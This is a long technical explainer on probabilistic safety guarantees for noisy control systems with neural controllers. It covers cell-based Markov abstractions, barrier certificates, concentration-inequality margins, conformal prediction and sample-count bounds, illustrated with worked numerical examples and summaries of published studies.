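*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) estimates the reachable states without using the equations of motion. It trains a diffusion model, a type of network used in many image generators, to remove artificial noise from simulated states. A state counts as reachable if the model reconstructs it with an error below a threshold. The method uses separate test data to set this threshold so that, with a chosen confidence, the predicted set misses at most a chosen share of the probability.

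The method needs a lower bound on the density to convert missed probability into missed volume. If the density is at least m throughout the reachable set, a set that misses a probability of ε misses a volume of at most ε/m. For x′ = x − x³ at t = 3, m is about 0.025, so missing 0.5 per cent of the probability can mean missing the whole interval from −0.1 to 0.1, a length of 0.2.

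## How can the probability of failure be bounded when the system is noisy?

Worst-case tools need a limit on every disturbance, and normally distributed noise has none. Take a closed loop with one state variable,

next x = 0.5x + w

where w is fresh noise at every step, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Any number, however large, is a possible value of x after one step, so the exact reachable set is the whole line. Suppose the system fails once x is at least 0.8 away from zero. A worst-case tool could never verify it. But from a start at zero, a failure at the first step takes noise of eight standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

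Noise makes it harder to propagate a probability density through the system, because one starting state can lead to many different states. Three other approaches give an upper bound on the failure probability without computing the density: dividing the state space into cells, finding a certificate function, and adding a noise margin to a worst-case set. They assume the noise distribution is known but don't need a distribution over starting states, because their bounds can hold for every starting state in a given set.

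### Moving between cells

A Markov chain jumps between finitely many states with fixed probabilities. The analyst can approximate a closed loop with a similar model by dividing the state space into cells and bounding the probability of moving from each cell to every other. Each probability is given as a range because it depends on where the state is within the cell. A solver then picks the values within these ranges that make failure most likely.

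Two cells are enough for a rough bound on the loop above. Let the inner cell contain the states within 0.4 of zero, and the outer cell those between 0.4 and 0.8 from zero. Without noise, a state in the inner cell moves to within 0.2 of zero, and a state in the outer cell moves to within 0.4. Leaving the inner cell therefore takes noise of at least two standard deviations in one direction, which has a probability of at most 0.023. Failing at the next step from the outer cell takes at least four standard deviations, which has a probability of at most 0.000032. The probability of staying in the outer cell is at most one half.

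With these worst-case values, the chain spends about 4.4 per cent of its time in the outer cell. The bound on the failure probability therefore rises by about 0.044 × 0.000032 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per step, or 0.0014 over 1,000 steps. The true probability, starting from zero, is below 5 × 10⁻⁹. The bound is much larger because the solver puts the state at the edge of its cell at every step. Narrower cells reduce this error, but their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

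With a neural controller, the analyst must also determine which commands the network gives in each cell. Bacci and Parker (2020) did this in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* for networks that choose between a few fixed actions, such as pushing a cart left or right. The randomness in their model comes from faulty hardware, which carries out the chosen action twice with probability 0.2.

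The MOSAIC algorithm bounds the network's outputs over a box of states and keeps halving the box until the network's action is the same throughout each piece. It then moves each piece through the plant with interval arithmetic, once for the single action and once for the doubled one. The resulting boxes form a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with some open choices. Here the open choice is which piece of the box contains the state. The highest failure probability over all choices is an upper bound on the failure probability from any state in the initial box.

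This analysis is necessary because the system can start from infinitely many states. From a single state, two outcomes per step would give at most 128 different runs over seven steps, and a computer could simulate them all.

Bacci and Parker tested a pendulum and a cart-pole over seven steps, each with a network of three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The pendulum's decision process had about 225,000 states, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The cart-pole's had up to 75,000 states, and the analysis took about 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's initial set, the upper bound on the failure probability was zero, which amounts to a worst-case proof of safety over those steps. High bounds elsewhere are harder to interpret because MOSAIC computes no lower bounds to compare them with. At the usual 0.02 seconds per step, seven steps of the cart-pole cover 0.14 seconds of motion, while the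 cart-pole problem in the ARCH competition lasts ten seconds.

Continuous noise has infinitely many outcomes, so the transition probabilities need a different calculation. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a linear plant with normally distributed noise. For two cells A and B, a constraint solver checks whether any state in A could have a probability of at least q of moving to B. If no such state exists, q is an upper bound on that probability, and a binary search over q finds a small bound.

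The upper bounds on the transition probabilities from one cell can add up to more than 1. Suppose the states in its left half move to B with probability 0.9, and those in its right half move to C with probability 0.9. If the failure probability from B and from C is at most 0.1, multiplying each transition bound by 0.1 and adding the results gives 0.18. No state can have both transition probabilities at once, so a bound of 0.1 would be enough. Sun and colleagues therefore limit the total to 1 and assign probability to the most dangerous cells first, up to each cell's upper bound. They also merge cells that are too far apart to be likely destinations of the same state.

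The test problem was a robot that steers through a room using a laser scanner and a network with 32 neurons. For one cell, the bounds were always higher than the failure rate in about 10,000 simulated runs, as they should be, but the gap widened as the horizon grew.

### Aircraft and planning tasks

Aircraft collision avoidance suits this approach because engineers already design these systems as Markov decision processes. The ACAS X family stores the resulting advice in large numeric tables, which a neural network can approximate. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced two open-source imitations, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, and verified their networks with reachability analysis.

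Sydney Katz and others later computed probabilistic guarantees for collision avoidance networks. Their method uses a verification tool to find which advice the network might give in each cell, and adapts the cells to keep this list short. If several pieces of advice remain possible, the model checker's calculation uses the most dangerous one. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2026), Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann describe this work as specialised to a flight-control case study.

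Their own method groups states by logical conditions instead of dividing them into a grid. It starts with one condition, whether the state is unsafe, and adds others, such as x + y ≤ 1, where the bound is too loose. To find these places, it collects paths to failure in the simplified model until their total probability exceeds the limit under test. The paths prove a violation only if the network can produce all of them from the same starting state. If they need different starting states, the method adds conditions that separate those states. It can derive both upper and lower bounds and does not limit the number of steps.

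Vinzent and colleagues tested it on planning tasks whose state variables are whole numbers. In the block-stacking tasks, blocks sometimes drop onto the table at random, and the policy fails if too many lie there. In the transport task, a truck may drop a package when it carries more than one. The table shows some of their results for networks with two hidden layers. The failure probability shown is the one from the worst starting state.

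| Task | Neurons per layer | Failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 s |
| Transport | 32 | 0.1 to 1 | unfinished |

The analysis finished in 16 of 32 cases within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, while general-purpose model checkers finished in one. But ten of the 16 policies have a failure probability of at least 0.95, and the lowest upper bound is 0.19. The method can therefore measure large risks, but these results don't establish whether it could certify a small one. It also does not yet handle continuous state variables, so it cannot analyse a cart-pole.

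### How many cells are too many?

The number of cells limits these tools even without a neural network to analyse. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report: Stochastic Models* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports results for systems such as heated buildings and vehicles, where most of the tools design the controller themselves.

One building model has seven state variables, and the controller must keep a room within half a degree of 20 °C for six steps. The tool IntervalMDP.jl divided the state space into 4.9 million cells and computed for about two hours. The success probability it guaranteed was below 10⁻¹⁰ from every starting state. For a vehicle model with seven state variables, the tool ran for 31 hours and guaranteed no positive probability of success, because no cell lay entirely inside the target region.

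Another tool, SySCoRe, first replaces the seven-variable building model with a two-variable one and accounts for the difference between them. It took 71 seconds to guarantee a success probability of 0.973 from the best starting state. The two tools may not have solved the same problem, since implementations use different equations, according to the report. Still, a good two-variable model helps more than a faster search through millions of cells.

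### Certificates

A certificate is a single function V of the state that bounds the failure probability without following the runs. It has to meet three conditions:

V(x) ≥ 0 for every state

V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state

average of V(next x) ≤ V(x) + c for every safe state

The average is over the noise, and c is a constant. For a run that starts at x₀ and lasts T steps, these conditions imply

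failure probability ≤ V(x₀) + cT

To see why, we can stop each run as soon as it fails, so that its V no longer changes. The average of V over all runs then rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most V(x₀) + cT. V is at least 1 for every failed run and at least 0 for every other run, so the average is at least the share of failed runs.

Control theorists call V a barrier certificate. If c is 0, the values of V along a run form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is never above its current one. The bound is then V(x₀) for all time. This can happen if the noise shrinks with the state, as in

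next x = (0.5 + w)x

With V(x) = (x/0.8)², the average of V(next x) is 0.26V(x), so c is 0. A run that starts at 0.1 has at most a 1.6 per cent chance of ever reaching 0.8 in either direction.

In the original loop, where the noise does not shrink, the same V gives c = 0.0156. From a start at zero, the bound is 0.16 after ten steps and reaches 1 after 64. A steeper function works much better:

V(x) = exp(30x² − 19.2)

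This V equals 1 at x = 0.8. The average of V(next x) is about 1.58 exp(18.75x² − 19.2), which exceeds V(x) by the most at x = 0, where the difference is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. The bound after 1,000 steps is then 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Both functions are valid certificates for the same system, so a poor bound may be due more to the choice of V than to a high probability of failure.

### Finding a certificate

*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) gives V one constant value per cell. The average then becomes a sum of each cell's value times the probability of landing there. If the controller is fixed and limits on these probabilities are known, a linear program can find the best values.

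For the two cells from before, the best choice is V = 0 in the inner cell, 0.00006 in the outer cell and 1 in the unsafe set. This gives c = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which equals the Markov bound's growth per step because both calculations use the same worst-case transition probabilities. Mazouz and colleagues also choose one command per cell while they optimise V, so their method designs a controller instead of checking a trained network.

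For plants with polynomial equations, V can be a polynomial too. The tool PRoTECT writes each condition as a requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares, which can never be negative, and a semidefinite program searches for suitable coefficients. Abate and colleagues list these guarantees:

| Problem | State variables | Degree of V | Safety probability at least | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
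| Anaesthesia | 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator, discrete time | 2 | 6 | 0.80 | 15.3 s |
| Integrator chain | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 32.2 s |

They also report 0.999 for a building with four state variables, but the initial set in their description lies outside the state space, so that figure is hard to interpret. The computing times are short, but the integrator chain's guarantee of 0.75 over five steps would be far too weak for a safety-critical system.

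A neural network can also serve as the certificate. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains one together with a neural controller, for noisy systems in continuous time that must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. In continuous time, the third condition limits the average rate at which V changes. For one state variable that drifts at speed f(x), with noise of strength g(x), this rate is

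V′(x)f(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x)

The verifier therefore has to bound the certificate network's first two derivatives and the controller's output, which affects f.

Ordinary training checks the condition only at sampled states, and a small violation between the samples can invalidate the bound. If V rises by 0.0001 more per step than c allows in some region, and the runs stay there for 1,000 steps, the true failure probability can exceed the bound by 0.1. *Training with Hard Constraints* computes bounds that hold over whole regions and includes them in the training loss, so that training reduces the worst possible violation. This method scaled considerably better than existing ones, but its practical limit was around five state variables.

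A Lipschitz constant can also extend results from sampled states to the states between them, as it does for simulated runs. Vinzent and colleagues mention that Zikelic and others (2023) learned certified policies for systems with Lipschitz-continuous dynamics and random disturbances.

### Adding a noise margin to a worst-case set

Engineers can also use worst-case analysis to enclose the set of states the system could reach without noise, then enlarge that enclosure by a margin that the effect of the noise is unlikely to exceed.

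The crudest margin comes from capping the noise. In the loop next x = 0.5x + w, each w stays within four standard deviations, or 0.4, with probability 0.99994. If the noise took its worst value every time, x could rise to

0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + … = 0.8

The long-run standard deviation of x is 0.1/√(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.115, so a margin of 0.8 is 6.9 standard deviations wide. The margin is this wide because it allows for noise that is four of its own standard deviations from zero at every step, always with the same sign. In practice, positive and negative noise largely cancel.

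A concentration inequality accounts for this cancellation by limiting how far a random quantity is likely to be from its mean. Many such inequalities apply to sub-Gaussian variables, whose extreme values are at most about as likely as those of a normal variable. More precisely, X is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy v if

average of exp(λ(X − mean)) ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every number λ

The probability that X exceeds its mean by a or more is then at most exp(−λa + λ²v/2) for any positive λ. The best choice, λ = a/v, reduces this to exp(−a²/(2v)). Setting it equal to an allowed risk δ and solving for a gives the margin

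a = √(2v ln(1/δ))

In the example, v follows the rule "next v = 0.25v + 0.01" and settles at 0.0133. The engineer splits the allowed risk equally between the two directions. For a total risk of 0.0001 at any one step, the margin is 0.51, compared with 0.8 from the cap.

The margin would be much larger if the engineer used only the variance of x. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with variance v, gives a one-direction margin of √(v(1 − δ)/δ). With δ = 0.0001 this is 11.5, compared with 0.50 for the corresponding sub-Gaussian margin.

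### What contraction contributes

These margins stay bounded because every step halves the effect of earlier noise. The capped margin builds up like the step errors of an enclosure, so it settles only if the loop's Lipschitz constant L is below 1. For one state variable and normal noise with variance σ², the variance proxy follows

next v = L²v + σ²

even if the loop is nonlinear. With L = 1.1 and the same noise as before, the capped margin is about 466 after 50 steps, and the concentration margin is 114. The second is better, but neither would be of much use.

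A concentration bound can be looser than the worst-case bound. Suppose the noise has mean zero and never exceeds 0.4 in magnitude, but its distribution is otherwise unknown. For L = 0.5, the worst-case margin is 0.8 and holds with certainty, while the sub-Gaussian margin for a risk of 0.0001 is 2.1, because the last few noise values dominate x and have little chance to cancel. For L = 0.99, many values contribute, and the sub-Gaussian margin is 12.6, compared with a worst-case margin of 40.

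The contraction rate can also determine which of several valid margins is useful. *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (Moussa, Ito and Ishii, 2026) studies linear systems whose coefficients change at random. This randomness is harder to handle than additive noise because its effect depends on the current state.

Two methods have been proposed for carrying the margin forward. The sub-Gaussian method updates v at each step by assuming the worst coefficients. The sub-exponential method averages over the coefficients, but its inequality holds only for small λ, so for very small risks δ its margin grows in proportion to ln(1/δ) rather than √ln(1/δ).

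In an example with three state variables, the sub-Gaussian margin after nine steps was tighter than the sub-exponential margin for risks below about 0.0045 and looser for risks above it.

Optimising the sub-Gaussian set separately at each step gave a margin that grew substantially over 60 steps. The margin from a cruder version that used a round set at every step grew much more slowly, and it is certain to converge because even the worst coefficients shrink a round set slightly. As with worst-case enclosures, the tightest set at one step may not lead to the tightest set later.

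### Probabilistic zonotopes

A probabilistic zonotope combines bounded errors and normal noise in one representation. Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, use the form

z = c + ε₁g₁ + … + ε_h g_h + ν₁s₁ + … + ν_m s_m

The weights ε lie between −1 and 1, as in an ordinary zonotope, and the weights ν are independent normal variables with standard deviation 1. To get a bounded set, the tool restricts each ν to an interval [−γ, γ]. It chooses γ so that all the ν weights stay within this interval with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.0001, γ is 3.89 for one noise variable and 4.15 for three.

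The margin depends on when the tool makes this cut. The variances of independent normal terms add, so the noise in the running example sums to a single normal term with a standard deviation of 0.115. Cutting this term gives a margin of 3.89 × 0.115 = 0.45. If the tool cut the noise at every step, the bounds themselves would add, and the margin would be 0.78.

Modares and colleagues apply the representation to linear systems they learn from measurements. They treat the disturbances that acted during the measurements separately from future ones. The past disturbances are unknown but fixed, so the data can narrow them down, which reduces the set of possible models. Future disturbances remain random and enter the prediction at every step.

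Neither this paper nor the one by Moussa and colleagues analyses a neural controller. A ReLU does not map a probabilistic zonotope exactly to another one, because it turns a normal variable with mean zero into one that equals zero with probability one half. Concentration-based margins are easier to apply to neural controllers. Moussa and colleagues cite extensions to nonlinear systems, which include loops with neural networks if the required assumptions hold. A worst-case tool could then enclose the states the loop can reach without noise, and the margin would cover the noise. The analyst would also need a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole loop, preferably below 1.

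### Why the bounds loosen with time

A margin that holds with high probability at each step can still fail during a long run. If the risk is at most 0.0001 per step, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most

1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1

If failures at different steps are independent, the total risk is 0.095, so this sum is nearly exact. It is much too high if the same few runs are outside the margin at many steps.

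The engineer can compensate by allowing less risk per step. To keep the total over 1,000 steps at 0.0001, each step may contribute at most 10⁻⁷. In the running example, this widens the concentration margin only from 0.51 to 0.67, because the margin depends on the square root of a logarithm. Cantelli's margin for one direction would widen from 11.5 to 365.

The table gives upper bounds on the probability that x moves at least 0.8 away from zero in runs that start at zero. The last row is the sum of the exact normal probabilities for each step, which are available only because this loop is linear.

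| Method | 10 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic certificate | 0.16 | no useful bound |
| Noise capped at four deviations | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 |
| Two cells | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Exponential certificate | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Concentration inequality | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Exact normal probabilities | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

All the bounds grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but they start from very different levels. Part of this growth reflects a real increase in the probability of failure, because normally distributed noise gives every step some chance of failure, however small. The system will therefore eventually fail with probability 1, so no method can prove a bound below 1 for an unlimited horizon in this example.

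Abate and colleagues note that SySCoRe's error does not grow linearly, which lets it give useful guarantees even without a time limit. When they lengthened the task for the seven-variable building in two stages, the guaranteed success probability fell from 0.973 to 0.962 and then 0.954. For a four-variable building, it fell from 0.973 to 0.958 and then 0.847. A longer task is harder to complete, so these drops combine the real loss of success probability with any loosening of the bound.

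## What can simulations alone guarantee about rare failures?

A statistical test requires only that the engineer can run the closed loop, whereas certificates and transition models require the plant's equations and an analysis of the network. The engineer draws a starting state and disturbances at random, simulates the run, records whether it fails, and repeats. The calculation uses only these outcomes, so a network with a billion neurons needs no more runs than one with a hundred, although each run takes longer. The runs must be independent and follow the same distribution as the system's real use.

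### How many failure-free runs are enough?

Let p be the true failure probability and ε the limit the engineer wants to establish. If p is above ε, a single run is safe with a probability below 1 − ε, and N independent runs are all safe with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. The engineer picks a small number β and makes N large enough that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

If N independent runs are all safe, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − β that the failure probability p is at most ε, provided that N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε). When ε is small, this bound is roughly ln(1/β)/ε.

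| Failure probability at most | Confidence | Failure-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 6,905 |
| 0.1% | 99.9999% | 13,809 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 6.9 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 6.9 billion |

Higher confidence requires few extra simulations, because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. But N grows in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the failure probability bound doubles the number of simulations. No analysis of the same outcomes can avoid this, because a controller that fails slightly more often than ε still has a chance of almost (1 − ε)^N of producing N safe runs, which are indistinguishable from those of a perfect controller.

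The confidence measures how reliably the test rejects controllers whose failure probability is too high, not what share of the controllers that pass are good. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 controllers, of which one never fails and the other 999 fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 runs. Each of the 999 passes a test of 6,905 runs with a probability of about 0.001, so on average one of them passes alongside the perfect controller. About half of the controllers that pass are then bad, although every test had a confidence of 99.9 per cent. An engineer who keeps adjusting one controller until it passes has the same problem, even with fresh runs each time.

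A test can also allow for some failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, describe the holdout method, which replaces (1 − ε)^N with the probability of seeing at most k failures in N runs:

Σ C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)^(N−j) ≤ β, with j running from 0 to k

Showing with 99.9 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1 per cent takes 6,905 runs if none fail and about 9,230 if one fails. The engineer has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because extending a failed test until it passes makes a wrong result more likely.

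### One catastrophe in a billion hours

European and US certification rules for large aeroplanes require catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", which the authorities' guidance defines as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. To show a rate this low by simulation with 99.9 per cent confidence, an engineer would need 6.9 billion failure-free hours, or about 790,000 years of flight. A thousand processors, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, would take 288 days, and the engineer would have to start again after any change to the network.

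Redundancy can reduce this number. Suppose a network fails at most once in 10,000 hours, and a separate monitor misses at most one in 100,000 of those failures. If the two fail independently, a catastrophe happens at most once in a billion hours. Testing them separately takes about 69,000 simulated hours for the network and 690,000 simulated network failures for the monitor. These tests do not establish independence, because fog that degrades the network's camera images may also degrade the monitor's.

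### Fitting a set to the runs

Counting failures answers a question about only one unsafe set. An engineer can compare an estimate of the reachable set with any unsafe set, including one chosen later. But the runs used to construct the estimate cannot also test it in the simple way above. For example, a set made of N tiny dots, one on each simulated end state, contains the end states of all N runs but almost none from future runs.

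Scenario optimisation avoids this by limiting the shape. The engineer chooses a family of convex shapes described by d numbers, such as boxes or ellipsoids, and finds the smallest member that contains all the samples. At most d samples determine the result. A box in the plane, for example, depends only on the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest samples. With confidence 1 − β, a new run falls outside with a probability of at most ε if

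Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, with i running from 0 to d − 1

For d = 1 this is the zero-failure rule again. The table gives the approximate number of runs for ε = β = 0.001.

| Shape | 2 state variables | 12 state variables |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 13,100 | 42,000 |
| Ellipsoid | 14,800 | 122,000 |

The engineer can also get a smaller set by discarding some outlying samples and using a version of the formula that accounts for the choice of outliers. Dietrich and colleagues tried this on the Duffing oscillator, a chaotic system with two state variables. With 72,347 runs, a 5 per cent limit and β = 10⁻⁹, they could discard 3,231 runs, which reduced the area of their ellipse by 2.6 from about 19.5. With 1,047 runs, they could discard only six, which reduced the area by 0.2.

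Ellipsoids fit curved or divided sets badly. Christoffel functions give more flexible shapes. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, list all products of the state variables up to a chosen degree in a vector v(x), average v(x)v(x)ᵀ over the samples to get a matrix M, and compute

q(x) = v(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(x)

The estimated set contains every x for which q(x) is no larger than its highest value on the samples. With one state variable and degree 1, q(x) is 1 + (x − mean)²/variance, so the set is an interval around the mean. With higher degrees, the set can have gaps. If half the samples lie evenly between −1.1 and −0.9 and half between 0.9 and 1.1, the degree-2 function is about 76 at zero and at most 5.4 on the samples. The set therefore excludes zero, which the convex hull of the samples would include.

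The matrix grows quickly with the number of state variables. At degree 10, two variables give 66 products, but twelve give 646,646, and storing the matrix would take over 3 terabytes. The fitted set also needs a separate method, such as a holdout test or conformal prediction, to provide a guarantee.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any prediction into a set with guaranteed average coverage. The engineer first chooses a score that measures how badly a run departs from the prediction, such as the largest distance between the simulated and the predicted position at any time. The next step is to compute this score for n held-out runs, which played no part in building the predictor, and sort the results. If the new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It is therefore at most the m-th smallest held-out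 score with a probability of at least m/(n + 1). For a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in place

m = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The final set contains everything whose score is no larger than this threshold.

For 99 per cent coverage, 98 runs are too few, because m would be 99. With 99 runs, m is still 99 and the threshold is the largest score. Taking the maximum over the whole run keeps the required number of runs low. If the engineer instead set a separate threshold for each of 12 state variables at each of 100 steps and divided the allowed error equally among them, the same guarantee would take 119,999 runs.

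The 99 per cent is an average over both starts and possible held-out sets. The computed set could therefore contain every run from 98 per cent of the starts and only half of the runs from the other 2 per cent. Coverage also varies with the held-out set used. With 99 runs, the probability that it falls below 99 per cent is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37 per cent. To reduce this probability to 0.1 per cent while still using the largest score, the engineer needs 688 runs, the same number that the zero-failure rule gives.

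Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a noisy linear system with five state variables in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 held-out runs each and aimed for 95 per cent coverage. The usual threshold, the fifth-largest score, gave too little coverage in 44 per cent of the samples, compared with 3.7 per cent for the second-largest score. The stricter threshold increased the volume of the final set by 27 per cent with 100 held-out runs, but by only 6 per cent with 1,000.

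The conformal sets were also much smaller than those from the worst-case method of Alanwar and colleagues, even though that method was given the true noise limits. The worst-case sets had 2.6 times the volume when the five noise components always moved together, and 47 million times the volume when the components varied independently. The conformal sets are smaller partly because their guarantee is weaker, since they may miss 5 per cent of runs. Most of the larger ratio comes from growth over time. Between the first and fifth steps, the worst-case sets grew by a factor of three million and the conformal sets by a factor of 2.2.

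### Neural controllers, quadcopters and cameras

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, applied conformal prediction to a hovering quadcopter with 12 state variables, random noise and a neural controller. Treating the controller as a black box, they trained a second network to predict each run from its starting state, used a worst-case tool to enclose all of that network's predictions, and enlarged the enclosure by a conformal bound on the prediction error.

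The target was 99.99 per cent coverage over 100 steps. The method used 40,000 runs to train the predictor, 2,000 to adjust the score and 20,000 to set the threshold. Training took about two hours, and the set computation took under three minutes. All 10,000 fresh runs stayed inside the enclosure, and the error bound alone held for 99.99 per cent of 300,000 runs. The guarantee is again an average over possible held-out sets, so coverage can fall below the target for a particular set. With 20,000 runs, the threshold is the second-largest score, which left a 41 per cent chance that the error bound's true coverage was below the target. The worst-case step adds some margin to the enclosure.

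The earlier method bounds the error with a box aligned with the state variables and centred on zero. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) tightens this bound by rotating the box to follow the directions in which the errors vary most and centring it on the average error. If the errors in two coordinates are nearly equal, for instance, the rotated box is a thin strip along the diagonal instead of a full square. The method also trains a small network for each of many time steps instead of one large network for the whole run. This let it cover 4,501 steps of a quadcopter's flight at 99.99 per cent, using 20,000 held-out runs, and 4,000 steps of a powertrain model with 27 state variables at 95 per cent, using 10,000 held-out runs.

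Worst-case tools lack a model of camera images, but statistics can take its place. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) studied Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a blurred image of 400 × 600 pixels, and a second chooses the thrust. They used conformal prediction to bound the position error, then passed that bound to the worst-case tool Verisig, which analysed the thrust network and the car's motion over 90 steps.

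The error depends strongly on where the car is, so the track is divided into regions with separate error bounds. The table compares this with an earlier method whose bounds vary by time step. Set size is the total width of the sets over all steps, and coverage is the share of 2,000 test runs that stayed within the error bounds.

| Error bounds | Set size | Time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.85 | 116 h | 95.1% |
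| Seven regions | 4.36 | 256 h | 95.2% |
| By time step | 5.51 | 48 h | 94.2% |

More regions gave smaller sets, but the analysis took longer because a set that straddles a border splits into branches. For a small racing car that steers by laser scanner, Geng and colleagues merged similar branches. With up to 25 branches per step, they proved a clearance of 9 centimetres from the walls in 49 hours. With up to 100, they proved 21 centimetres in 109 hours. Raising the limit to 500 took 336 hours and did not increase the proven clearance.

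*Bridging Dimensions* (2023) instead approximates a controller that has high-dimensional inputs with several small networks that take physical quantities as inputs. It computes reachable sets for the small networks, then enlarges them by a conformal bound on the difference between those networks and the original controller.

For a single, fixed failure condition, counting failures in simulation would give a stronger guarantee than most of these sets. If none of the 2,000 Mountain Car test runs failed, the failure probability would be below 0.35 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, whereas the conformal bounds allow 5 per cent of runs to leave the set. The sets justify the extra computation when the engineer also wants to know where the system can go, or does not yet know which states to forbid.

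### Pick-to-Learn

Holding runs back for testing leaves fewer for building the set or the controller. Pick-to-Learn uses every run for both purposes. It starts from a rough design based on a few runs and checks it on the rest. If any run violates the requirement, the algorithm adds the worst one to a training list, redesigns from that list and checks again, until every run outside the list meets the requirement.

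A short training list gives a strong guarantee, because the design then depends on few runs and all the others act as a test. The simplest form of the argument fixes k runs in advance. If the design they produce has a failure probability above ε, the other N − k runs all pass with a probability below (1 − ε)^(N−k). There are C(N, k) ways to choose the k runs and at most N possible values of k, so it is enough that

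N · C(N, k) · (1 − ε)^(N−k) ≤ β

If 20 of 2,000 runs determine the design, this gives an ε of about 6 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. Paccagnan and colleagues use a tighter formula, also based on compression.

A comparison of the methods on the Duffing oscillator used Christoffel sets of degree 10, 2,000 runs and 99 per cent confidence. Pick-to-Learn's guaranteed limit on the missed probability averaged 3.4 per cent. With the other methods tuned to comparable limits, the median set area was 0.362 for Pick-to-Learn, 0.406 for a holdout test and 0.410 for conformal prediction.

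The same procedure can train and certify a neural controller, and was demonstrated on two robots that pass through a narrow gap. In another test, a drone with six state variables had to reach a target in gusty wind. With 50 recorded wind sequences, Pick-to-Learn guaranteed a success probability of 64 per cent on average, compared with 38 per cent for a method that divides the state space into cells. Both figures are far below the success probabilities that matter for rare failures.

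### When a small missed probability is a large missed region

A set that misses little probability can still miss a large region, as in the earlier example of x′ = x − x³. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask how many runs it takes to recover the reachable set itself, so that every reachable state is within a distance r of the estimate and every estimated state is within r of a reachable one.

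Let n be the number of state variables, T the horizon, R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set, and L a Lipschitz constant of the equations of motion, so that runs move apart by a factor of at most e^(LT). Liu and colleagues prove that with fewer than

(e^(LT) R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2β)) / 2^(n+1)

independent runs, every method fails with a probability above β on at least one system in the class they study. For R/r = 10, LT = 1 and β = 0.001, this is about 106,000 runs with four state variables and 10¹⁴ with twelve. The zero-failure rule asks for 6,905 runs in both cases, because it limits only the probability of failure. Padded convex hulls face the same exponential growth.

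The theorem does not cover methods that choose each starting state based on earlier runs. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, such targeted sampling reduced the number of runs needed but did not slow its growth with the dimension.

### Making failures more common

Rare-event simulation estimates small probabilities from far fewer runs than plain random sampling by steering the simulations towards failure. The engineer must know the noise distribution or be able to restart the simulator from a saved state, so black-box access is not enough.

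Importance sampling draws the disturbances from a different distribution, under which failures are common, and gives each failing run a weight to correct for this. The weight is the run's probability density under the true distribution divided by its density under the new one. Suppose a system fails when a normal disturbance z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exceeds 5. The failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and plain simulation needs about 350 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10 per cent. If the engineer draws z with mean 5 instead, about half the runs fail, each with the weight

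exp(12.5 − 5z)

About 570 runs then give the same accuracy.

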